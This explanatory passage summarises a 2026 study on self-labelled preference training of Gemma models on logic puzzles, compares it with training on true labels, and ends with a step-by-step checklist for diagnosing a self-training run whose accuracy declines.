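*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely a training loop without outside labels can match one with true labels. The puzzles were about people who either always lie or always tell the truth, and a program can check the answers. Google's Gemma 3 4B wrote several solutions to each puzzle and judged each one repeatedly. Solutions it consistently called correct or incorrect formed preference pairs for DPO. The training puzzles had two or three people,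 and the test puzzles had up to eight.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 31.0% |
| One self-labelled round | 40.7% |
| Three self-labelled rounds | 44.1% |
| One round with true labels | 46.6% |
| One self-labelled round, then one with true labels | 53.2% |
| Two self-labelled rounds, then one with true labels | 52.6% |

Three self-labelled rounds did slightly worse than one round with true labels. The second self-labelled round also did not help when a round with true labels followed. The best use of limited true labels here was to run one self-labelled round first and then use the labels in the next round.

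The order mattered in a related test that moved from easy puzzles to harder ones involving four or five people. Self-labelling the easy puzzles and using true labels for the harder ones gave 53.3%, the same as using true labels for both. Using true labels for the easy puzzles and self-labelling the harder ones gave at most 48.0%. This doesn't directly contradict Sun and colleagues, because the difficulty of the labelled puzzles changed along with the timing. But it suggests using true labels for the prompts where the model's self-labels are least reliable.

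A larger model, Gemma 3 12B, came much closer to matching true labels. It criticised and revised its own solutions, and training on the revisions raised its accuracy from 47.5% to 52.8%, compared with 53.6% for training on true labels. However, the 53.6% came from only one round of true labels, and a second round, on harder puzzles, added almost seven points for the 4B model. The same method brought no gain for a 1B model, which often turned correct solutions into wrong ones.

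On open-ended mathematics and science questions, self-training the 4B model raised its score by only 1.6 points on one set of competition problems and lowered it slightly on school mathematics. Qi and colleagues suspect that the model could not reliably tell a plausible but flawed solution from a correct one. Preferences are also open-ended, so the puzzle results may be closer to the best case for a reward model than to the typical result.

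### What to do when a run declines

The steps below put the cheapest checks first. The prices use Huang and colleagues' estimate of 67 cents per human comparison.

1. **Stop the loop.** Save the current model and its training set, because the later steps need both. If the decline is within the measurement error, label more held-out pairs before drawing a conclusion.

2. **Return to the best checkpoint.** Use the round with the best held-out score, or the earlier one if two are too close to separate. If no further rounds are needed, the work ends here.

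3. **Audit the kept labels.** Draw about 200 pseudo-labelled pairs at random from the last training set and have people judge them without seeing the model's verdict, which costs about $130. If 85% of the labels are right, the standard error is 2.5 points. Labels that are much less accurate than their stated confidence call for recalibration or a stricter filter. If the labels are accurate, the cause is more likely to be too many passes over the data or a filter that has dropped whole topics.

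4. **Buy labels where the rounds disagree.** Run the best and the latest model on the unlabelled pairs and buy labels for pairs they rank differently, since each of these labels corrects a mistake by one of the two. Add a random sample as well, because mistakes that both models share never appear among the disagreements. Labels used for training can no longer serve as held-out data.

5. **Restart with the new labels.** Train from the original language model on the seed labels and the new human labels, and let the resulting model relabel the pool. Discard doubtful pseudo-labels at this point, since CARE's results show that a modest number of true labels may not outweigh many false ones. Soft labels are worth trying if the audit found many errors. If the new run peaks at about the same accuracy as the old one, spend the remaining budget on human labels instead of further rounds.
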